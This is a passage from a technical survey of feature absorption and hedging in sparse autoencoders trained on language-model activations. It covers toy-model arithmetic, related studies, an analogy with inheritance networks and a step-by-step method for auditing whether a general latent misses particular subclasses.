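The implication from child to parent may also have exceptions. Chanin and colleagues ran a version in which the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. A merged decoder direction then causes errors, because it adds d(bird) to inputs that contain no bird. The SAE absorbed the parent feature only partially, and the parent latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In this setup, an L1 coefficient of 0.005 only weakens the parent latent when the child is present, but a coefficient of 0.02 turns it off completely. Absorption therefore does not require a strict is-a relation, since a strong statistical association and a large enough penalty can also produce it.

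TopK designs have no L1 penalty, but they have the same problem. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the highest activations across a batch of inputs so that each input has k active latents on average. They used 12 features and set k to 2. The parent was present on 40 per cent of inputs, the child on 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten features on 15 per cent. A faithful code needs 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input, more than the 2 allowed. Absorption removes the 0.24, which lowers the total to 1.90. The SAE learned the absorbed code, which in this case reduces the reconstruction error itself.

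Tying the weights, so that each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction, removes absorption from the toy model. The absorbed "bird" latent needs −d(penguin) in its encoder but not in its decoder, which tying makes impossible. Tied SAEs also recover the right directions when ten features share nine dimensions, though their reconstructions are no longer perfect. These are toy results, and a real SAE has far more overlapping features to separate.

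### Is absorption a property of the objective?

The proof compares codes within one chosen family, so it leaves open whether a quite different solution could keep both latents and still be optimal. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, answers this for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, where each input's activations can be any non-negative values instead of coming from an encoder. He derives a condition that every optimal solution must meet.

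For two latents, the condition uses each latent's activations after subtracting their average and rescaling them so that the lowest value is −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of values that the "penguin" latent takes while the "bird" latent is off. In a faithful code, the "penguin" latent is always off when the "bird" latent is off, so that range is the single value −1. The cosine similarity must then be 1, which would make the two directions identical. A faithful code with distinct directions for a class and its subclass is therefore never optimal.

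In the absorbed code, the "penguin" latent fires while the "bird" latent is off. At the toy model's rates, the range is then −1 to 19, and any angle satisfies the condition. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

He checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to involve hierarchies. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" did. Whether two latents form a hierarchy therefore depends on the texts as well as the SAE. The absence of violations on web text is weaker evidence of absorption than it may seem, because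 a few inputs on which the child fires strongly without the parent are enough to widen the range.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a hierarchy in which the parent is present exactly when at least one of its children is, and links absorption patterns in it to partial minima of the loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. In the paper's example, one latent responds only to Border Collies while another responds to the three remaining dog breeds. Training can get stuck in such a state, which would explain why more careful training does not remove absorption.

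An SAE can prefer narrow latents for reasons other than hierarchy. When decoder directions have length 1, reconstructing an input with a single latent that points straight at it always gives a lower L1 penalty than adding up two latents with different directions. Dorrell shows that if latents were unlimited, one optimal solution would give each data point its own latent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a data distribution with no coarse or fine levels, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. So the narrow latents of a wide SAE are poor evidence that the language model organises its concepts in the same way.

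### Hedging in SAEs that are too narrow

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption, because fewer subclasses have latents that could take over the general direction. It also creates a different distortion called hedging, in which a feature has no latent of its own and a latent for a correlated feature includes part of it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced hedging to the reconstruction error.

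They used an SAE with a single latent and kept the toy model's rates for parent and child. Ideally, the latent would represent "bird" and ignore "penguin". The trained latent instead contained a component of "penguin" about a quarter as large as its "bird" component, in both the encoder and the decoder. We can reproduce this figure by finding the single direction that leaves the smallest squared error, ignoring offsets and the penalty. A latent for d(bird) alone reconstructs other birds perfectly and misses all of d(penguin) on 5 per cent of inputs, for an average error of 0.050. Adding a little of d(penguin) causes small errors on other birds but reduces the larger error on penguins. The best mixture has 0.24 units of d(penguin) for each unit of d(bird), with an average error of 0.038.

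A stronger L1 penalty does not help in this case, because the extra component does not make the latent fire more often. Tying the encoder and decoder weights would not help either, because hedging affects both equally. Features that are merely correlated can also cause hedging. When the second feature occurred on 20 per cent of inputs with the first and 10 per cent of inputs without it, the latent mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1.

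With a positive mixture, the "bird" latent responds more strongly to penguins, so this kind of hedging does not stop it from firing. Negative correlation is more of a concern. When the second feature was rarer when the first was present (10 per cent against 20 per cent), the latent included a *negative* component of the second, and a stronger penalty did not remove this either. If most texts about ice do not mention birds, a narrow SAE with no latent for ice might subtract some of d(ice) in its "bird" latent. Texts about penguins often mention ice, so the latent would score lower on them even though the SAE had learned nothing specific to penguins.

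To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was far more severe at widths of 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some. Choosing a width therefore means trading one of the two distortions against the other.

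### Thresholds, competition and weak features

A JumpReLU threshold that is too high for atypical members can also make partial absorption look complete. For instance, a threshold of 0.3 would set the 0.22 activation in the partial absorption table to zero.

A latent in a TopK SAE can have a positive score but stay off because k others score higher. Zhang and colleagues call this *rank interference*. Such competition can also be useful, because it switches latents off on inputs outside their concept. For 12 of 15 image and review concepts, the best detector they found in either TopK or ReLU SAEs was a single TopK latent.

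They also looked at why first-letter latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B miss some words, using tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the letter latent did not. In TopK SAEs with k = 20, the letter latent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. On those tokens it had detected the letter, but at least 20 other latents scored higher. Its score was rarely close to the cutoff. For k of 80 or more, its median rank was between about 500 and 2,900, so raising k slightly would not have made it fire.

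When a TopK SAE is trained to use one latent for a penguin, the "bird" score only has to fall below the cut-off, not below zero. The "bird" latent's failure to activate can therefore be both rank interference and absorption. To tell absorption from accidental crowding, an auditor has to check whether another active latent adds the bird direction to the reconstruction.

The encoder may help less with this than the toy model suggests. In the toy model, the encoder directions of the two latents have a cosine similarity of −0.71, but Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of letter latents and their more specific latents were nearly orthogonal. A cosine similarity near zero does not rule out exceptions in the encoder, however, because a general latent that subtracted 100 subclass directions equally would have a cosine similarity of only about −0.10 with each.

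Some misses have other explanations. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words, and no other latent had taken over the rest. These SAEs had no latent for the letter. In other cases, the language model represented the letter weakly. For the most common type of letter latent, a linear probe typically recognised the letter in 97 per cent of the words that the latent caught, but in only 36 per cent of those that it missed. The latent for "m" missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "me". These verbs are clear members under the set reading of "starts with m", but the SAE did not cause the misses.

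| Cause of silence | What produces it | Effect of a wider SAE | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| absorption | sparsity penalty or limited k | worse | a specific latent fires and adds the general direction |
| hedging with a negative component | reconstruction error, too few latents | better | the same foreign component in encoder and decoder |
| threshold | cut-off above the scores of weak members | no direct effect | the score is positive but below the threshold |
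| accidental crowding in TopK | other latents score higher | probably worse, as more latents compete | the score is positive, and no active latent adds the general direction |
| weak feature in the model | the language model | none | a linear probe fails on the same inputs |

Several causes can act on one latent at once, so finding one sign does not exclude the others.

### HiPACE and the opposite loss

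*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense. It examines when an SAE should stop representing subclasses separately and keep only a latent for the class, an outcome it calls parent absorption. The "penguin" latent then disappears, and the "bird" latent still fires on penguins. In the sense used so far, the "penguin" latent remains and the "bird" latent does not fire on them. A test of whether the "bird" latent fires on penguins would therefore detect absorption in the earlier sense but miss parent absorption.

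Their model gives each subclass the direction v + αrᵢ. Here v is the direction of the class, rᵢ is what distinguishes subclass i, and α is the size of that difference. The vectors v and rᵢ have length 1 and are all at right angles. If an input contains k subclasses at once, its vector is

x = k·v + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. We can compare two codes:

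- One latent per subclass reconstructs x exactly with k active latents, at a cost of λk.
- A single latent for the class loses all the differences, at a cost of α²k + λ.

The single latent is cheaper once λ exceeds the threshold

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for k = 2 and about 1.33α² for k = 4, or 0.50 and 0.33 when α = 0.5. It falls as k rises because the single latent replaces more active latents. For k = 1 there is no threshold, since both options need only one latent and the subclass latent has no error. By the theorem, parent absorption is therefore never better for a text about penguins alone.

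Neither code represents the hierarchy faithfully. The subclass latents have directions v + αrᵢ, so each already contains the class direction, and this dictionary has no separate latent for the class. In the terms of *A is for Absorption*, the subclasses have absorbed the class completely. A faithful code would use v together with the separate differences rᵢ. It needs k + 1 active latents for an exact reconstruction, one more than the subclass code, so its sparsity penalty is always higher. In this model, raising the penalty past the threshold replaces the loss of the class latent with the loss of the subclasses.

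Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². In all 30, the penalty at which the single latent gave a lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more subclasses was within 5.3 per cent of the prediction. This check computes the same two losses that the theorem compares, so it confirms the algebra and the use of a typical k but doesn't show what training does. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, and 12 changed from one code to the other within one step of the predicted budget. The four exceptions all had families of 16 subclasses, and their dictionaries kept a class latent alongside latents for the differences.

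The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. One test used 50 families of WordNet nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The prediction, registered in advance, was that members of families with a higher threshold would be less likely to share one strongest latent, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was instead +0.41. A repeat on Pythia-410m also failed, with a correlation of +0.49. Much of the problem was traced to family size, which affects both the threshold and the chance that members share a latent.

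They then tried a different measure, the gap between how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family's direction and how well they match its members' directions. With family size held constant, the gap correlated with the threshold as predicted, at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. They fixed the method before applying it to new families and obtained −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these values. This is a real replication, but they chose the measure after the first one had failed, and they estimated the family's direction differently in each layer. They also calculated the threshold using family size in place of k, the number of subclasses present at once, so with family size held constant, the threshold varies only through α². The result therefore shows that the gap is smaller in families whose members differ more, which is less specific than the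 relationship in the formula.

*Feature Hedging* found that hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so we would expect the two to be closely aligned in a hedged latent as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues treat hedging as a mismatch between these directions, and rule it out as an explanation because the relevant latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between them. Their experiment on the language model's behaviour is also inconclusive. Adding either a family's direction or a member's direction to the activations in layer 6 raised the score of the correct category by a median of 0.052. This shows that both directions influence the model, but it cannot separate the class from its subclasses.

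## Failure patterns that inheritance research leads us to expect

Brachman's complaint about cancelled class links also applies to a "bird" latent that doesn't activate on penguins. If SAEs resemble inheritance networks in other ways, they should also have counterparts to the other known faults of those networks.

Inheritance networks are only an analogy for SAEs. An inheritance network stores rules that people wrote, and its errors are false conclusions. An SAE instead describes activation vectors, and an absorbed code describes a penguin's vector accurately, including the bird component. The error arises when someone uses the "bird" latent to decide whether the input is a bird. We therefore have to check each prediction against what sparsity training rewards, which changes the last two predictions in the table. "Untested" means that none of the studies named so far measured the pattern.

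| Problem in an inheritance network | Expected sign in an SAE | Status |
|---|---|---|
| an exception cancels the class link as well as the property | "bird" is off on penguins, and the "penguin" latent adds d(bird) | observed, mostly for the spelling of words |
| drowning: one exception blocks every inherited property | all tools that read the "bird" latent miss the same subclass | untested, but follows from the absorbed code |
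| a redundant link changes the answer | the word "bird" earlier in the text changes whether the latent fires on "penguin" | partly supported, in a toy model |
| two parents conflict, which gives several extensions | a different parent latent is silent in different training runs | untested; the arithmetic usually predicts that both are silent |
| exceptions have their own exceptions | "bird" is off on penguins but on again for some kinds of penguin | untested; the arithmetic usually predicts one continuous gap |

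### Cancelling membership

Feature absorption is the counterpart of the first problem, but in real SAEs the gap involves more than a single cancelled link. Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens on which general and absorbing latents fire in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one example, a latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens on which a latent for "st" fired instead. No absorbing latent's tokens were a subset of the general latent's, which is true by definition because an absorbing latent fires where the general one does not. Each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1 per cent of the tokens that the general latent missed. By analogy, a "bird" latent might lose some penguin texts to a "penguin" latent, others to an "Antarctica" latent and others to a "zoo" latent. An auditor who examined only the "penguin" latent would then find only a small part of the gap.

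Many misses are also unrelated to absorption. Across whole SAEs, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the share of a letter's tokens on which the general latent was off and another latent related to that letter was on, but at only 0.15 with the plain miss rate.

### Losing everything that depends on the class

Because penguins break one rule about typical birds, System Z also stops them from inheriting other typical properties, such as wings and feathers. Something similar can happen when several tools use the same latent. Suppose a team uses a "bird" latent to filter texts, count mentions of birds and trace why the model predicts the word "feathers". If the latent doesn't activate on penguins, all three uses will fail on them.

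The tracing error is the hardest to notice. Researchers often test what a latent does by setting it to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. In the absorbed code, zeroing the "bird" latent removes d(bird) from the reconstruction of a sparrow but changes nothing for a penguin, because the "penguin" latent supplies d(bird) there. The prediction of "feathers" would weaken only for sparrows, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept "bird" for penguins.

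The analogy fails here. System Z cannot conclude that penguins have wings, but the language model can still infer it from the bird direction in the reconstruction, so only the person reading the latent loses information.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a language model's conclusions can depend on a single link. Sakata and colleagues found that changing only an item's direct parent could also change the model's predictions about higher classes, although success varied between models and subjects. Their result concerns the language model's representations, so it doesn't show that SAE latents fail in this way.

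### When the text already contains "bird"

In shortest-path inheritance, adding the redundant fact that Tweety is a bird can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An absorbed latent may also respond to redundant information. Its encoder direction is d(bird) − d(penguin), so its score on a penguin token is the strength of "bird" minus the strength of "penguin". If both are 1, the score is 0 and the latent does not fire. If an earlier phrase such as "this flightless bird" raises the strength of "bird" to 1.5, the score becomes 0.5 and the latent can fire.

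Here the redundant word corrects the error instead of causing it. Chanin and colleagues' toy model supports this prediction, since its partially absorbed "bird" latent did not fire on penguins when the bird feature had strength 0.75 but fired weakly at 1.00. In a TopK SAE the redundant word could have the opposite effect, because extra words may activate extra latents that compete for the k places.

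The choice of test texts matters because a latent that misses penguins elsewhere could do well on an encyclopaedia article about them, which will probably call them birds in its first sentence. The word "bird" helps only if it comes before the mention of the penguin. If the latent fires more often after "bird", its score on penguins without that word was probably just below the threshold. Partial absorption, a high threshold and a weak feature in the model would all produce that result, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

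### Two parents and different training runs

Suppose a penguin is both a bird and a sea animal, and the model has a feature for each class and one for what is distinctive about penguins. By analogy with the Nixon diamond, we might expect one of the two general latents to go silent, with chance deciding which. The L1 penalty predicts something else. With orthogonal directions of strength 1 and decoder directions of length 1, the possible codes for a penguin cost:

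- 3 if all three latents fire
- 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 if the "penguin" latent absorbs one parent
- √3 ≈ 1.73 if it absorbs both

The sparsest code therefore leaves both parents inactive. However, a TopK SAE with exactly two places available for these features can reconstruct the penguin perfectly with "bird" inactive, with "sea animal" inactive or with both inactive. The reconstruction error is zero in each case, so the outcome may depend on the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights.

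The latents an SAE learns depend heavily on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent, and when nine were compared, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

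Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs disagree. Absorption increases with lower k and longer training, but both made their SAEs agree more. Only the effect of width fits, since wider SAEs have more absorption and agreed less. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that more training data increased agreement but did not systematically reduce absorption. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2 to 29 per cent as the training data grew from 5 million to 50 million tokens.

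Much of the disagreement seems to involve minor latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that about half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents fired less than half as often, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction. Together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in each run, but along different axes. These differences are unlike the choice between extensions, whose conclusions contradict each other. A "bird" latent is probably common and meaningful enough to be stable.

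One result does fit the idea of spare places. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent, whereas in L1 SAEs it stayed below 1 per cent. A larger k allows more equally good codes. But this result covers all latents and does not show that parent latents alternate in being inactive.

These matching methods could also miss the failure. A faithful "bird" latent has the encoder direction d(bird), and one that doesn't fire on penguins has d(bird) − d(penguin). These encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the cut-off of 0.7, and the latents' decoder directions are identical. Paulo and Belrose's test could therefore count the two as the same latent.

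Comparing activations would work better. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) matches latents by how they fire and can divide one latent's activity among several counterparts. In its model of absorption, the share of the general latent's squared activation assigned to the other SAE's specific latent equals the share absorbed. If 5 per cent of inputs contain penguins and 20 per cent contain other birds, all with equal strength, this share is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 per cent.

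An auditor who has several SAEs for the same layer, trained with different seeds, can compare them to narrow down the cause of a failure. If the "bird" latent doesn't fire on penguins in only some runs, the training objective probably doesn't determine whether it fires on them. If it doesn't fire on them in any run, the more likely cause is that absorption consistently lowers the training loss or that the feature is weak in the language model itself.

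### Exceptions to exceptions

Molluscs normally have shells. Cephalopods are molluscs that normally lack them, but the nautilus, a cephalopod, has one. The matching pattern in an SAE would be a "bird" latent that fires on most birds, does not fire on most penguins, but does fire on emperor penguins.

The absorbed code does not normally alternate like this. Suppose an emperor penguin's vector is d(bird) + d(penguin) + d(emperor). The "bird" latent, with encoder direction d(bird) − d(penguin), scores 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire. Nothing in training favors turning it back on, because one "emperor" latent can represent the whole vector with an L1 penalty of 1.73, and having "bird" fire as well would raise the penalty to 2.41. We should therefore expect the gap to cover all kinds of penguins.

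The latent could fire again on less typical penguins, which the model represents as only weakly penguins. If a rockhopper's vector had a "bird" strength of 1 and a "penguin" strength of 0.4, the score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This pattern would suggest that the encoder subtracts the penguin direction and that the model represents all these animals as birds. A "flies" latent with the same pattern could be correct, for example if it fires on cartoon penguins that fly.

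### Frequent subclasses or atypical ones

Absorption should affect subclasses common enough to have their own latents, whereas people who write default rules make exceptions for atypical cases. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under idealised assumptions, SAEs of limited width recover the most common features first. A narrow SAE is therefore more likely to have a latent for sparrows than for cassowaries.

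Auditors can use this to distinguish absorption from a weak feature in the model. In the table, we assume that sparrows and penguins are common enough in the SAE's training text to have their own latents, and that dunnocks (small brown garden birds) and cassowaries (large flightless birds) are too rare.

| Subclass | Frequency | Typicality | If absorption is the cause | If weak membership is the cause |
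|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | common | typical | "bird" off | "bird" on |
| penguin | common | atypical | "bird" off | "bird" off |
| dunnock | rare | typical | "bird" on | "bird" on |
| cassowary | rare | atypical | "bird" on | "bird" off |

Sparrows and cassowaries are more useful test cases than penguins, for which both explanations predict that the latent won't fire. But rarity can itself make a feature weak, because the model has seen few examples. If the latent doesn't fire on cassowaries, a linear probe is therefore also needed. The boundary between common and rare also depends on the SAE, since a wider one has latents for rarer birds.

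The best evidence for frequency comes from SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They followed the best latent for words beginning with "a" and measured its recall on four groups of these words:

| Latents in the SAE | k | Recall on "ah" (%) | "ab" (%) | "ap" (%) | "as" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
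| 131,072 | 128 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle SAE, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, whose decoder direction also contained some of the general "a" direction. "Ah" had no such latent, and the general "a" latent still fired on all the "ah" words. Words beginning with "ah" are rarer in English than words in the other three groups, as the frequency account predicts, though counts from the SAE's training data would be stronger evidence. The spelling task can't rule out an effect of typicality, because all words that begin with "a" are equally typical examples.

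Peng and colleagues raised k as they made the SAEs wider, so the recovery at the largest width need not contradict the finding that wider SAEs have more absorption. When they used k = 128 at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared. The shortage of active latents therefore seems to have caused the gap, as the sparsity account predicts.

*C²R* (2026), which trains SAEs with an extra term meant to reduce absorption, offers less direct evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, it found a rank correlation of 0.40 between a letter's frequency and its absorption rate across the 26 letters, but the ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Both correlations use the frequency of the letter, which is the general class, whereas the prediction concerns the frequency of the subclass. By contrast, the model's own representation was weak for the Indonesian verbs that an "m" latent missed in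 the work of Zhang and colleagues. Both causes therefore occur, and no study named so far has compared them on classes whose members differ in typicality.

### How networks learn rules and exceptions

A model may represent atypical members of a class weakly, depending on how it learned the class. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works this out exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities. The networks learned to predict the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

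The mathematics splits the training data into independent distinctions, such as animal versus plant and bird versus fish. Each has a strength s that reflects how much of the data it explains. Starting from small weights, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the small starting value. A distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Broad distinctions explain more of the data, so the network learns animal versus plant before bird versus fish.

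This order produces temporary errors. While the network can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, it predicts the same properties for the canary and the salmon. Since only one of them flies, the network predicts a value of about one half for the salmon's flight. The error disappears once the network learns to tell birds from fish. Networks with a single layer of weights never show this error, because they learn all the distinctions at about the same rate.

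We can extend Saxe and colleagues' argument to exceptions within a class, which they did not study. A network that has learned "bird" but not "penguin" would predict that penguins fly. Learning about penguins would later correct this prediction by adding a finer distinction, without needing to remove penguins from the birds. The theory also implies that an atypical item lies less far along the axis for its class than a typical one, because its position depends on the properties it shares with other members. A penguin could therefore have a weaker bird component even in a fully trained network.

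Later work on language models mostly supports the order from broad to narrow:

- Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through training. It began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within each group. For two other groups, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time.
- *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also found that models acquire broad categories faster than narrow ones.
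- *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found that a partly trained model accepted words from sibling subcategories in positions where it had never seen them, but did not accept words from other categories.
- *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tested a simpler explanation in image classifiers, that they recognise broad classes early because these depend on coarse visual detail. Experiments with blurred images did not support it.

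*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested the resulting representations more directly. The study added facts about eight invented entities to the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The entities formed a three-level hierarchy that the models could infer only from shared properties. Clustering the entities' vectors recovered the whole hierarchy in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia-160M. Larger models extended new facts to related entities less strongly, perhaps because they memorised facts one by one. Every entity inherited all the properties of its class, however, so the study provides no evidence about exceptions.

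Networks can partly learn an exception, lose some of it while learning the rule, and then recover it, so "rule first, exception later" is too simple. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks to reproduce a smooth curve with one segment raised by 0.8. When this segment supplied about 15 per cent of the training examples, the height the networks added there first reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 as they learned the rest of the curve, and then recovered. The drop was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5 per cent of the examples and almost zero at 40 per cent. It hardly occurred on one of the four curves tested.

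If language models behave similarly, then for part of training they are most likely to apply the general rule wrongly to rare exceptions. A partly trained model might treat a rare flightless bird as able to fly, and a "flies" latent that fired on that bird would be faithful to the model. Rarity would have the opposite effect in the SAE, where a "bird" latent is more likely to miss a common bird than a rare one.

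## Testing a general latent with labelled subclasses

An auditor who suspects that a "bird" latent misses penguins has to show that it does so consistently, that the language model represents those penguins as birds and, if possible, which latent has taken over the bird direction. Chanin and colleagues worked out much of the method for spelling. Extended to subclasses, it has eight steps:

1. List the subclasses.
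2. Collect texts about each one, in equal numbers.
3. Train a linear probe for the class with some subclasses left out.
4. Find the general latent, or the group of latents into which it has split.
5. Compute recall for each subclass.
6. Keep the misses that the probe classifies correctly.
7. Find the latent that carries the class direction on those misses.
8. Switch that latent off and measure the change in the model's output, then repeat with the class direction removed from the latent.

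### Subclasses and texts

WordNet has a long list of birds, but some are so rare that the model may know little about them, and some names have other meanings (a crane can also be a machine). No such list exists for "harmful request", so an expert has to write one, perhaps starting from the categories in a usage policy. The list should contain only clear members of the class. It should include common and rare subclasses, as well as typical and atypical ones, because absorption and weak membership would produce different patterns of misses.

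As far as possible, the texts should differ only in the bird. Fixed sentences with a gap for the bird's name give tight control but are unnatural. A language model can also write the texts. When Tian and colleagues generated texts resembling those that activate a latent, they found in early trials that adding a description of the latent to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. It is therefore safer to start from real sparrow texts that activate the "bird" latent and have the language model replace the sparrows with penguins. Some results will be odd, such as a penguin at a garden feeder, so the auditor should also test naturally occurring penguin texts.

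No text should use the word "bird" before the penguin appears, since that word could activate the latent. The set also needs non-birds in similar settings, such as seals on the ice, to test the probe and the latent's precision.

The auditor must also choose where in the text to read the latent. Reading it at the last token of "penguin" tests whether it responds to the animal's name. Taking its highest activation anywhere in the text is closer to how a filter works, but that activation may come from some other word. The auditor must read the probe and the latent at the same token, or a disagreement between them could come from the difference in position.

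### Training the probe without penguins

If the probe's training data include penguins, it can combine a direction for most birds with a separate direction for penguins, so its success would not show that the model represents penguins and sparrows in a common way. If we train the probe on nine other subclasses and it still accepts penguins, they lie on the bird side of a boundary fitted without them. Leaving out each of the ten subclasses in turn requires ten probes, but each is a logistic regression and takes little compute to train. Leaving out all seabirds together makes the test stricter.

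Sometimes only the probe trained with penguins classifies them as birds. The activations then contain the information, but not along the direction that other birds share. We wouldn't expect a latent for that shared direction to fire on penguins, so the result is better recorded as undecided than as a missed subclass.

Chanin and colleagues used an easier test for their own probes. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested them on the rest, so variants of one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", could appear in both sets.

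### Choosing the general latent

An auditor who has a latent labelled "bird" should still check whether another latent fits the class better. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with that letter's probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and choosing the latent with a 1-sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results.

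If "bird" has split into "songbird" and "seabird", the auditor has to test the two latents as a group, counting a hit when either fires. The usual rule adds a latent to the group if it raises the F1 of a k-sparse probe by more than 0.03. But when the subclasses are balanced, this rule can hide the failure the test is meant to find. Suppose the "bird" latent has a recall of 0.97 on nine subclasses and 0.05 on penguins, and never fires on non-birds. Adding a "penguin" latent that brings recall on penguins up to 0.97 raises F1 from 0.935 to 0.985. That increase of 0.05 is as large as in some of Chanin and colleagues' genuine splits. The rule would therefore count "penguin" as one of the general latents, and the results would no longer show that the "bird" latent misses most penguins.

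If penguins were only 1 per cent of the data, the same latent would raise F1 by about 0.005 and stay out of the group. But the outcome should not depend on how common penguins are in the data. It is better to choose the group using only the subclasses the probe was trained on, so that penguins don't affect which latents we then test on them.

### Recall for each subclass

In this example, the average recall over equal numbers of texts is

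(9 × 0.97 + 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.878

That might prompt a closer look. If penguins make up 1 per cent of the data, the average is

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.961

This recall is only 0.009 below that of a latent with no gap. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) similarly points out that an overall reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5 per cent of latents behaving incorrectly, provided the others compensate.

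With 200 texts per subclass, the latent misses 54 of the 1,800 texts about other birds and 190 of the 200 about penguins. The 54 misses may come from unusual sentences or from competition between latents, but any explanation of the 190 has to involve penguins. If the probe detects a bird in 180 of those 190 texts, the model represented a bird in them and the latent missed it. The other ten are excluded from the analysis, because the latent can't be expected to detect a bird where the probe finds none.

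For some purposes the audit can stop here. Someone who wants to use the latent as a filter, for example, now knows that it fails on penguins. The remaining steps are needed to explain the failure and choose a repair, since absorption and a badly set threshold require different repairs.

### Which latent carries the direction

Let p be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A latent with activation z and decoder direction d adds z(d·p) units of the class direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues suggest comparing this with the amount in the activation vector x:

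share = z(d·p) ÷ (x·p)

An absorbing latent has a large share on the misses, but its cosine similarity with the probe can still be small, because a high activation makes up for weak alignment.

In the SAE from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the "starts with S" latent (6510) reached an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, fired instead. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. An auditor who looked only for latents closely aligned with the probe would have missed it.

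### Switching the latent off

A large share shows that the latent supplies the direction, but not that the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means setting the latent to zero. Their prompts gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and left the last answer open. They measured

m = score of the correct letter − average score of the other 25 letters

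where the scores are the model's raw outputs (logits) for each possible next token. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's answer.

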